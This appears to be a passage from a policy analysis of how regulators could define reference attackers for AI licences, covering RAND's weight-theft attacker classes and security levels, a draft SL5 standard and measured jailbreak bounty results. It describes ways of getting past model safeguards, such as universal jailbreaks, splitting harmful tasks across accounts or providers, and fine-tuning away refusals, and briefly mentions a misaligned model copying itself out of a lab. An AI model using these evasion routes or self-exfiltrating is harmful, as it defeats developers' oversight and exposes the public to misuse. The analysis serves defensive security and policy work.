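However, the regulation sets no schedule for this before the certificate expires. National authorities must check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year. If they checked 4% at random, about four in five certificates would go five years without such a check. Checks this infrequent would be a weak safeguard for an AI licence if jailbreaks improve within months.

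### The bounded attacker in cryptography

Cryptographers define a break as winning a game. In a common game for encryption, the attacker submits two messages of equal length, the defender encrypts one chosen by coin toss, and the attacker must identify which it was. The attacker can also request encryptions of a limited number of other messages. The scheme is secure if no attacker within the limits on queries and computation does noticeably better than guessing.

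AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. For one standard way of encrypting long messages with it, called counter mode, cryptographers have proved that

P(attacker wins) ≤ 1/2 + ε + q²/2¹²⁹

Here q is the number of blocks encrypted, and ε is how well an attacker with about the same computing power could tell AES from a truly random scrambling. The proof is a reduction, which means it turns any method of winning the game more often into a method of telling AES from random scrambling, something cryptographers believe is infeasible.

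Under this formula, the guarantee weakens with each query. For 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 18 terabytes, the last term is less than two in a quadrillion. At 2⁶⁴ blocks it reaches one half, and the proof no longer guarantees anything. The limit on the attacker's computation enters the formula through ε. The shortest AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

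Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break, so its designers left a security margin. AES-128, the version with the shortest key, repeats its scrambling step for ten rounds. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better attack on a seven-round version, found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still requires encrypting an impractical number of chosen messages. The full cipher therefore has a margin of three rounds against this attack.

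Other assumptions have held up less well. The same model found a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and used it to recover the secret key of a small test version in under four hours on one server. On November 30, Anthropic published new ways for a quantum computer to attack two recent encryption standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, so it poses no immediate threat.

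A proof can also fail to protect a scheme even when the underlying hard problem remains hard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions, all of them in how the constructions used the hard problem. For instance, one scheme was supposed to commit a sender to a single message, but the sender could later open the commitment to any message.

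### What AI safeguards lack

Nobody has shown that jailbreaking a model would require solving a problem that experts accept as hard, so developers can only point to failed attacks. Confidence in AES also rests on failed attacks, but cryptographers have been attacking the same published design for more than 25 years, whereas a developer may change its filters every day. AI defences also have a much worse record, since Nasr and colleagues got past most of those they tested.

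AI safeguards also lack a precise definition of a break. In the encryption game, the attacker either picks the right message or doesn't, and the coffee card either deducts the price or doesn't. With a chatbot, someone has to judge whether an answer gives seriously harmful help, and competent judges may disagree about an answer that is vague or mostly repeats a textbook. A user might also assemble a dangerous plan from answers that each look harmless.

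A testing standard can set a threshold for success, as Timm and colleagues did for universal jailbreaks. This makes results comparable, but it does not measure how much such a jailbreak would help someone build a weapon. A developer can stop a user after 5,000 requests, but there is no formula like the one for AES to calculate from that number the chance that the user has already got what they wanted.

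## Which attackers must the protection of model weights withstand?

Theft is easier to define than misuse, because a thief either obtains a working copy of the model or does not. The tiers now used to describe attackers who try to steal weights come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). AI companies had begun to promise more security for more dangerous models, but had no common way to say which attackers a given set of measures would stop. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, then defined five classes of attacking operation and five matching levels of protection. The report covers only theft and copying of the weights, not sabotage or misuse through normal access.

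### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacity, or OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they already have | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | A hobbyist's attempt |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
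| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | A crime syndicate's attack |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | An intelligence agency's standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | One of a leading state's few top priorities |

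OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher, who have much less money and expertise than a syndicate but considerable access.

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that carry them out. The same intelligence service might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wants the weights. A regulator therefore can't choose a class just by listing who might attack.

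The budgets cover only the operation itself. OC4's $10 million comes to about $100,000 per person for the year, which would be little if the team also had to develop its own tools. RAND warns that an attack costs states much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing, because states reuse tools and access they have already paid for. An attacker without these would need more than $10 million to mount the same attack.

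RAND's attacker classes specify six of the nine components of a reference adversary: skill, money, time, access, accomplices and tools. A seventh, the goal, is always to get the weights. The classes give little detail about the attacker's knowledge of the system and don't specify how many attempts it makes against a particular developer. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that number covers all their targets.

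### What each level promises

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is meant to thwart the attacker class with the same number. RAND lists benchmark measures for each level, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system should do | Examples of measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "Likely thwart" amateur attempts | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
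| SL2 | "Likely thwart" most opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | "Likely thwart" crime syndicates or insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, a programme to detect disloyal staff | 2 |
| SL4 | "Likely thwart" most standard state operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top secret information | 8 |

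At the first four security levels, a developer's defences will probably work, but at the fifth and highest, SL5, it need only be plausible to claim that they will. A regulator that found a developer had reached SL5 would therefore be finding that its claim to security was plausible, not that it was secure. American nuclear plants, by contrast, must be able to defend against their design basis threat with "high assurance".

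RAND also says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer might reach the same protection with different measures, or carry out every listed measure and still have a weakness specific to its own systems. Extra spending in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent software defences, for example, do not stop a bribed employee who has physical access to the machine.

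### From attack methods to security measures

RAND defined the attackers by their resources, but it built the levels from a list of methods. It collected 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining access controls
- bypassing the main security system
- exploiting weaknesses particular to AI
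- reaching protected data or networks
- gaining physical access
- attacking through suppliers
- recruiting or pressuring people.

RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence of real use, or if several experts vouched for uses that had never become public. It also included a few vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely.

Experts then scored each vector for each class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). The score is roughly the chance that a single operation of that class could carry out the attack against an average technology company with SL1 protection. If the attack was meant to defeat a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence too. An attack counted as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps remained.

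RAND generally put the measures against a vector in the lowest level whose matching class scored above 1. For example, if a vector scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, the measures against it start at SL3. If its OC3 score were 1, they would start at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for the three weaker classes, OC1 to OC3, and higher for OC4 or OC5.

The rule is cautious in that it treats an attack that scores 2 the same as one that scores 5. But an attack that scores 1 is hard but still possible, so SL3 may lack a specific defence against an attack that a criminal group would occasionally manage.

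Besides applying the rule, RAND had experts adjust the levels over several rounds to account for interactions between measures and the need for a second defence when the first fails. This probably improved the levels, but nobody can now recalculate them from the scores. The scores also describe how attackers would fare against a weakly protected company, not one at SL3. The claim that SL3 would likely thwart OC3 therefore rests on the experts' judgement rather than on trials.

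### Weak points in the scale

RAND ranks attackers on one scale that combines funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure, and each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. Some attackers don't fit this scale, such as an heir with $5 million and no technical skill, who has more money than an OC3 attacker but less expertise than an OC1 attacker. RAND advises readers to pick the class that fits best and adjust their defences where the attacker differs. This is sensible advice for a security team, but it would let two licence applicants put the same attacker in different classes.

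OC3 is the most awkward class because it combines crime syndicates with insiders. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, but the measures only partly overlap, and the SL3 benchmark includes both sets. A developer that is "almost at SL3" might therefore be well defended against criminals but poorly defended against its own staff, or the reverse, and a regulator would need to know which. The problem is simpler at SL2, which does not cover insiders at all, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

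Each OC3 score is based on the member of the class that is best at that attack. Together, the scores can therefore describe an attacker with both a syndicate's skill at breaking software and an employee's access to the building. Few attackers have both, although a syndicate that bribed an employee would come close.

The experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones. Their views on SL1 and SL2 largely converged, but some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about specific measures, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some insisted on and others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

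More interviews might not settle these disputes, because much of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most capable intruders also usually go unnoticed for years. RAND therefore concludes that its scores may underestimate the threat. The lack of any known breach at a developer is likewise weak evidence that it could resist an attack by a state.

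RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state trying to copy the weights in secret. A government that used its legal and police powers against a company in its own territory would be much harder to resist.

### Repeated attempts

RAND's scores refer to a single operation but, as with jailbreaks, repeated attempts raise the risk. Suppose that a developer's defences stop 95% of OC4 operations. It holds a five-year licence, and foreign states mount two such operations against it each year. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

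1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If attackers try to steal the weights ten times before the licence expires, a defence that stops 19 out of 20 attempts leaves about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Reducing that chance to 5% would require stopping about 99.5% of attempts. These numbers and those in the following table are invented, because nobody knows the real rates.

| Chance of stopping each attempt | Chance of theft after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 30 |
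|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. The 5% might be the chance that the system has a single hidden flaw that every OC4 team would find. Ten attempts would then carry the same 5% risk as one, because the first team would succeed if any could. However, attackers who learn from their failures could push the risk above 40%. A developer that detects a failed attack can also learn from it.

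A regulator that adopted OC4 as its reference adversary would therefore also have to state how many operations it expects during the licence. Otherwise, it could not tell from "likely thwart" whether a developer would probably keep its weights or lose them.

### Stealing the know-how instead

Instead of stealing the weights, an attacker with enough computing power could steal the methods that produced them and train a similar model without any of the original developer's safeguards. RAND extended its framework to this kind of theft in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), which studies how to protect the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems.

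They kept the five attacker classes and the original 38 attack vectors, adapting some of them, and added six new vectors for a total of 44. The new ones mostly involve watching people or getting information out of them. Five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add measures to the corresponding levels for weights. A developer can aim for different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

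Weights are easier to guard than insights in one respect, because a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes. If hardware limited the data leaving a secure area to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the developer time to notice. An important insight may fit into a short conversation, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues protect insights mainly through compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it.

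The 20 experts at the workshop were most worried about people, including staff who take bribes and staff who say too much at a conference. They rated several vectors as feasible even for the least capable attackers (OC1), because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale, so a middling score might mean that the experts were split rather than that they all thought the attack moderately feasible.

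Stolen insights matter most when a licence requires protection against a state. A lone criminal who obtained a training method would still need the data, engineers and computers to use it, but could run stolen weights almost immediately.

### A draft standard for the top level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out what SL5 would require. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI companies and data centre operators, along with government specialists. Version 0.1 (March 2026) is a preliminary draft.

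Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker almost identical to OC5: the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work, up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. Besides protecting the weights, they want to keep insights secret and prevent sabotage of the models and the research. They treat a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider, but leave specific measures against it to later versions.

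The design has two layers of isolation. The developer trains and uses its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside this network, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. To move more data than the limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted storage devices. At least two vetted people must be present at all times wherever the weights are accessible.

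This makes some ordinary work difficult. Developers may want to train one model across several distant data centres, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit might make such training infeasible.

Serving customers is a further problem. The standard is designed mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, not one that offers a chatbot to the public. RAND's SL5 benchmark makes an exception to full isolation for weights in production use, and RAND calls for more research into how to serve customers at that level. A licence for a hosted model would have to cover the copies that answer customers' requests, and requiring SL5 for them today would probably amount to a ban on offering the model online.

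The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so a developer that met all its requirements would still not be at SL5. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Some of the necessary technology does not exist yet. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the computer's main processor for this protection, and chipmakers' own threat models exclude physical attacks. In 2024, RAND recommended developing special hardware to guard weights. In July 2026, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* still presented such hardware as a proposal.

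### Which levels developers can reach

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that others were well behind. This was a personal estimate, since the companies do not publish their levels.

The situation seems to have changed little since then. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same report but puts them below SL3. In both accounts, the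 companies could not reliably keep out a capable state. If they are below SL3, they may not reliably stop criminals or their own employees either.

Anthropic had announced four days earlier that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks, and longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks may be enough to fix particular weaknesses, but not to put up a shielded building or redesign a chip.

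Companies can probably reach level 3 on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two insight levels good ordinary practice, and note that security-conscious defence contractors already maintain measures like those at the third. Thiergart thought that only SL5 would require industry and government to work together, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL4 might already need government support. These views are compatible because knowledge spread among hundreds of employees is harder to protect than a set of files.

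Few dispute that SL5 needs the government. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a state's top-priority operation. Nevo proposes that the American government build and own secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run them jointly with companies. Intelligence agencies would stage mock attacks every three months, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy, and would warn companies about real threats.

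Nevo doubts that companies would pay for this themselves. They would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind competitors that did not.

Companies may also be unable to vet staff alone. The SL5 draft includes interviews, monitoring and restrictions on former employees, but leaves open whether any private scheme could catch a spy placed by a leading state. Thiergart considers the obvious alternative, the American government's security clearance process, too slow for AI companies, many of whose engineers are foreign citizens. Nevo suggests a new screening process, possibly with exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent.

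The nuclear approach to stronger attackers is harder to apply to model weights. The commission can leave those attackers to the government partly because an armed raid is obvious and takes time. Police or soldiers may arrive before the worst damage is done, and operators can still try to cool the reactor. A developer may not discover for years that someone has copied its weights, and by then nobody can get them back. The government would therefore have to provide most of its help against attackers the developer can't stop before any theft occurs.

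## How can the attacker who uses a model through its normal access be described?

Someone can misuse a hosted model through an ordinary paid account, without breaking into anything. RAND's classes of weight thief fit this person badly, because somebody with $1,000 and a few free days has little chance of stealing the weights but might still find a working jailbreak on a forum.

AI companies have no agreed scale for attackers who use a model through its normal access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model with strict filters against hacking, measures the effort, expertise and number of attempts an attacker would need. Each covers several things, which a regulator would have to specify separately.

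### Two kinds of skill

Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks used for hacking, which separates skill in the harmful field from skill at evading filters. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort and jailbreaking skill it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get it. A jailbreak might greatly help professional hackers but work only for someone unusually skilled at handling AI models.

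One way to describe this attacker is by their skill in the harmful field. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. They would typically need help over a long period, with many exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that non-experts usually can't check scientific claims themselves, so they need reliable, detailed answers for nearly every step. Most tests therefore look for universal jailbreaks.

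An expert may need only a good answer to a single hard question, so a safeguard that blocks universal jailbreaks but occasionally lets an answer through protects much better against novices than against experts.

No formal qualification certifies skill at evading safeguards. A regulator could instead look at a tester's record in earlier competitions, or measure how long the tester takes to get past old safeguards whose strength the regulator already knows.

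### Time and money

"Two weeks" could mean ten evenings or a team of five working full time, so a regulator should state the attacker's working time in person-hours. In two of Anthropic's large tests, participants averaged about 80 and 115 requests an hour. At 100 an hour, one person working full time for two weeks could send about 8,000 requests, if nobody stopped them.

Money can buy accounts, computing power, other people's skill or a finished jailbreak. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks give a rough idea of jailbreak prices. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for five questions on biology. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward to $50,000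 and made the programme permanent but private.

A person who can lawfully earn $50,000 for a jailbreak has little reason to sell it to one criminal for less, but could sell copies to several criminals. An unclaimed reward is also weak evidence that a jailbreak would cost more than the reward, since some capable people won't apply and the company won't admit others.

The terms of a bounty can also leave out attackers who matter. In 2025 OpenAI offered only $10,000 to a team that answered all ten questions with several prompts, even though somebody building a weapon would not care whether it took one prompt or several.

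### Query budget and number of accounts

The earlier calculation for a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts works for any failure rate. If each request independently has a chance *p* of success, all *n* requests fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance grows as follows.

| Requests | Chance of at least one success |
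|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A regulator can also solve the formula for n. To keep the attacker's chance below 5%, the developer would have to stop them after about 500 requests.

How many requests an attacker gets depends on how many accounts they can open and how long each one lasts. Suppose a developer bans an account after ten flagged requests, and its monitoring flags one attempt in five. An account then lasts about 50 attempts on average, so 100 accounts allow about 5,000 attempts and a 39% chance of success. If the monitoring flagged every attempt, the same accounts would allow 1,000 attempts and a 10% chance. Describing the attacker as having 5,000 requests therefore includes an assumption about how well the developer detects and bans people. It would be better to state the number of accounts and measure how long they last.

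The formula assumes that requests are independent, but attackers learn from refusals. Bans also end some attempts early, and they probably stop clumsy attackers sooner than careful ones.

Attackers also differ from each other. Suppose one attacker in 100 knows a technique that works once in 100 tries, and the other 99 have no chance at all. The average success rate is still 1 in 10,000 per try. But a random attacker who makes 10,000 tries has about a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% chance they would have if every attacker succeeded at the average rate. In a group of 100 random attackers, the chance that at least one knows the technique is 63%. A regulator cannot tell from the average rate alone whether all attackers have the same small chance or a few have a much larger one.

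A universal jailbreak breaks the assumption most severely, because an attacker who finds one can reuse it. For example, a project that needs 200 forbidden answers would take about two million requests if the attacker got each answer separately, at 1 success in 10,000. If the attacker instead finds a universal jailbreak after 10,000 requests, the project takes about 10,200 requests, and someone they share the jailbreak with would need only 200.

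### What large tests have measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much effort jailbreaks take. It protects its models with "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. In the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

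No participant got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers about as detailed as the unprotected model's, the best participant got six. One report had seemed to show complete success, but they traced it to a flaw in the software around the filters and did not count it. Leaving it out makes sense for judging the filters, but a regulator should count it because an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed.

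The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, so Anthropic built a more practical version and let the public attack it for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, none of them before the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

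If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Participants were probably learning, though the prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have contributed. The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

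*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four later systems, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it answered all eight.

| System | Requests | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
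|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, about one in 198,000 requests, compared with one in 53,000 for the first. But testers found so few that the difference could be due to chance. If the final system had been no better than the first, they would still have found at most one about 12% of the time.

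If real attackers found high-risk jailbreaks at the testers' rate of one in 198,000 requests, an attacker who sent 5,000 requests would have a 2.5% chance of finding one. Among 100 such attackers, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded. Most real attackers are probably less skilled than the testers, so 2.5% may be too high for a typical amateur.

A universal jailbreak may have existed even where the table lists "None". Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Total hours can hide this kind of weakness, because many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long one. The 183 participants in the first test spent about 26 hours each on average, while the universal jailbreak for the second system took one person 100 hours.

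The newer tests for Fable 5 concern hacking instead of weapons. Anthropic expects its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which comes close to specifying a reference adversary. In a public bounty run with the security company Gray Swan, participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours to break an older model with very similar safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

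Specialist testers from the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, took five days to adapt an earlier technique to the older model's final safeguards, and then got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The institute warns that its times do not measure how strong the safeguards are, because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks. Even so, a few days of specialist work achieved more than 1,000 hours of public attempts did, so a description of the attacker should include skill as well as hours.

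### Knowledge of the defences and help from AI

Testers rarely work as long as a determined attacker could. Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compensates by giving its red team other advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser filters to attack. This is reasonable, but nobody knows whether a complete description of a filter makes up for ten hours of lost testing time or a thousand, so a regulator would still want to state the attacker's knowledge and time separately.

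An attacker's knowledge includes the feedback they get from the model. An attacker who sees a plain refusal learns something different from one who receives a convincing but useless answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants sample questions with their scoring guides, so they knew more about what counted as success than a real attacker would.

Other AI models can now do much of the attacker's work. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker had up to 400 turns for each short hacking task and could start again when a filter blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Outsiders can't use that version of Opus, but they can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

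Participants in the public hacking bounty could consult other models, but they had no programmatic access to the model they were attacking, so they couldn't run large automated attacks. Anthropic gives this as one reason for caution about the results. If programs make most of the attempts, hours of human work become a poor measure of effort, so the description should also include which models the attacker has and how much computing they can pay for.

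How much a jailbreak matters also depends on what attackers can already do with other models. The American government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, an attacker who already had one of those models gained nothing from the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

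### Fine-tuning access and trusted users

A customer who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusal training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. It also warns that modest fine-tuning may restore dangerous knowledge that the developer has tried to delete.

An attacker who can fine-tune the model is different in kind from one who only has more time or requests. Skill at writing jailbreaks matters less, while suitable training examples and some knowledge of machine learning matter more. The query budget also matters much less. If the model refuses 9,999 requests in 10,000 before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, no realistic limit on requests will compensate for the change.

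A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, unlike one that publishes the weights, can inspect the training examples, keep its filters running on the fine-tuned model and ban the customer. But the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested relies partly on reading the model's internal activity, which fine-tuning might change, so the developer would have to test the filters again on fine-tuned models.

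Sharma et al. and Cunningham et al. looked for jailbreaks that work through prompts. Their results are therefore poor evidence about what customers with fine-tuning access could do, however many hours the testers worked. A regulator could use such evidence to license a model offered without fine-tuning access, but would need new evidence before the developer began to sell that access.

Exemptions for trusted users raise a similar problem. Vaccine researchers and security professionals need help that the filters would block, so Anthropic switches off some filters for organisations it has vetted. In 2025 it checked that each organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the rules in the past. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes a broader arrangement. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while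 vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for biology and, later, for hacking.

An attacker could pose as a researcher, steal a researcher's password or be one of the researchers. None of these requires a jailbreak, so the relevant evidence would be about identity checks, the customer's own security and how closely the developer monitors exempt accounts. The dishonest researcher resembles the insider in the nuclear rules, but works for a customer rather than the licence holder. A regulator should probably define a separate adversary for exempt accounts, because a developer with excellent filters could still be careless about vetting.

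### More than one person

A description of one individual can miss work that other people have already done, such as posting a universal jailbreak online. Anthropic's draft scale gives a jailbreak the highest availability score if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted finder has kept it secret. A novice with the same skills poses a much greater threat when the jailbreak is public.

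Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and aims to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering one. A description of the attacker should therefore state what the attacker can buy, at what price, and how long a purchased jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak that works for two days may be useless for a project that takes six months, unless the attacker can collect most of the answers at once or keep buying replacements.

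Attackers can also split a harmful task into requests that look innocent. There may be no jailbreak to detect, because the developer would allow each request if it came from someone else. A success rate per request is therefore the wrong measure for these attacks. Anthropic's automated attacker could divide its tasks into smaller pieces, and Anthropic counted completed tasks instead of blocked requests, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

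Splitting a job well takes knowledge of the field, which limits what a novice can do alone, but an expert accomplice or another AI model could supply the plan. The attacker could also spread the pieces over several accounts, which a developer might link, or over several companies' models, so that no single company sees enough to recognise the project. A regulator could include an attacker who uses several companies' models in a licence condition, but a test of one company's model would not show whether its safeguards could stop that attacker.

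## Whom do company policies, laws and licensing proposals name as the attacker?

Most published descriptions of the attacker come from AI companies' safety policies. Lawmakers have mostly told companies to write such policies and let them decide whom the safeguards must stop.

A company decides whether a model is dangerous by asking whom it could help, but to decide whether the safeguards are strong enough, it has to ask whom they must stop. These can be different people, because a science graduate who wants a weapon may get a finished jailbreak from someone much better at jailbreaking. A policy that describes only the graduate can establish when safeguards are needed, but it does not define a reference adversary.

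### Anthropic's first list of thieves

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023 and has revised it at least eight times. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 revision clarified which thieves the ASL-3 security standard covered. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards for models that reach a certain level of danger. ASL-3 was meant for models that could, for example, significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

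The list of attackers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, employees, corporate espionage teams, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It leaves out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources and can attack through previously unknown software flaws.

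Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against the groups on the list, but it did not define this phrase as a probability. It also did not specify the attackers' budget, team size or deadline, although RAND had done so a few months earlier. The only staffing figure was for the defence, with Anthropic expecting 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit depends on what private guards can reasonably stop, however much harm a stronger attacker could do. Anthropic's reasoning works for a state that wants help building a weapon, because it probably already employs people who can build one. The reasoning works less well if the state leaks or sells the weights it stole, because the eventual users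 may be much less capable than the state.

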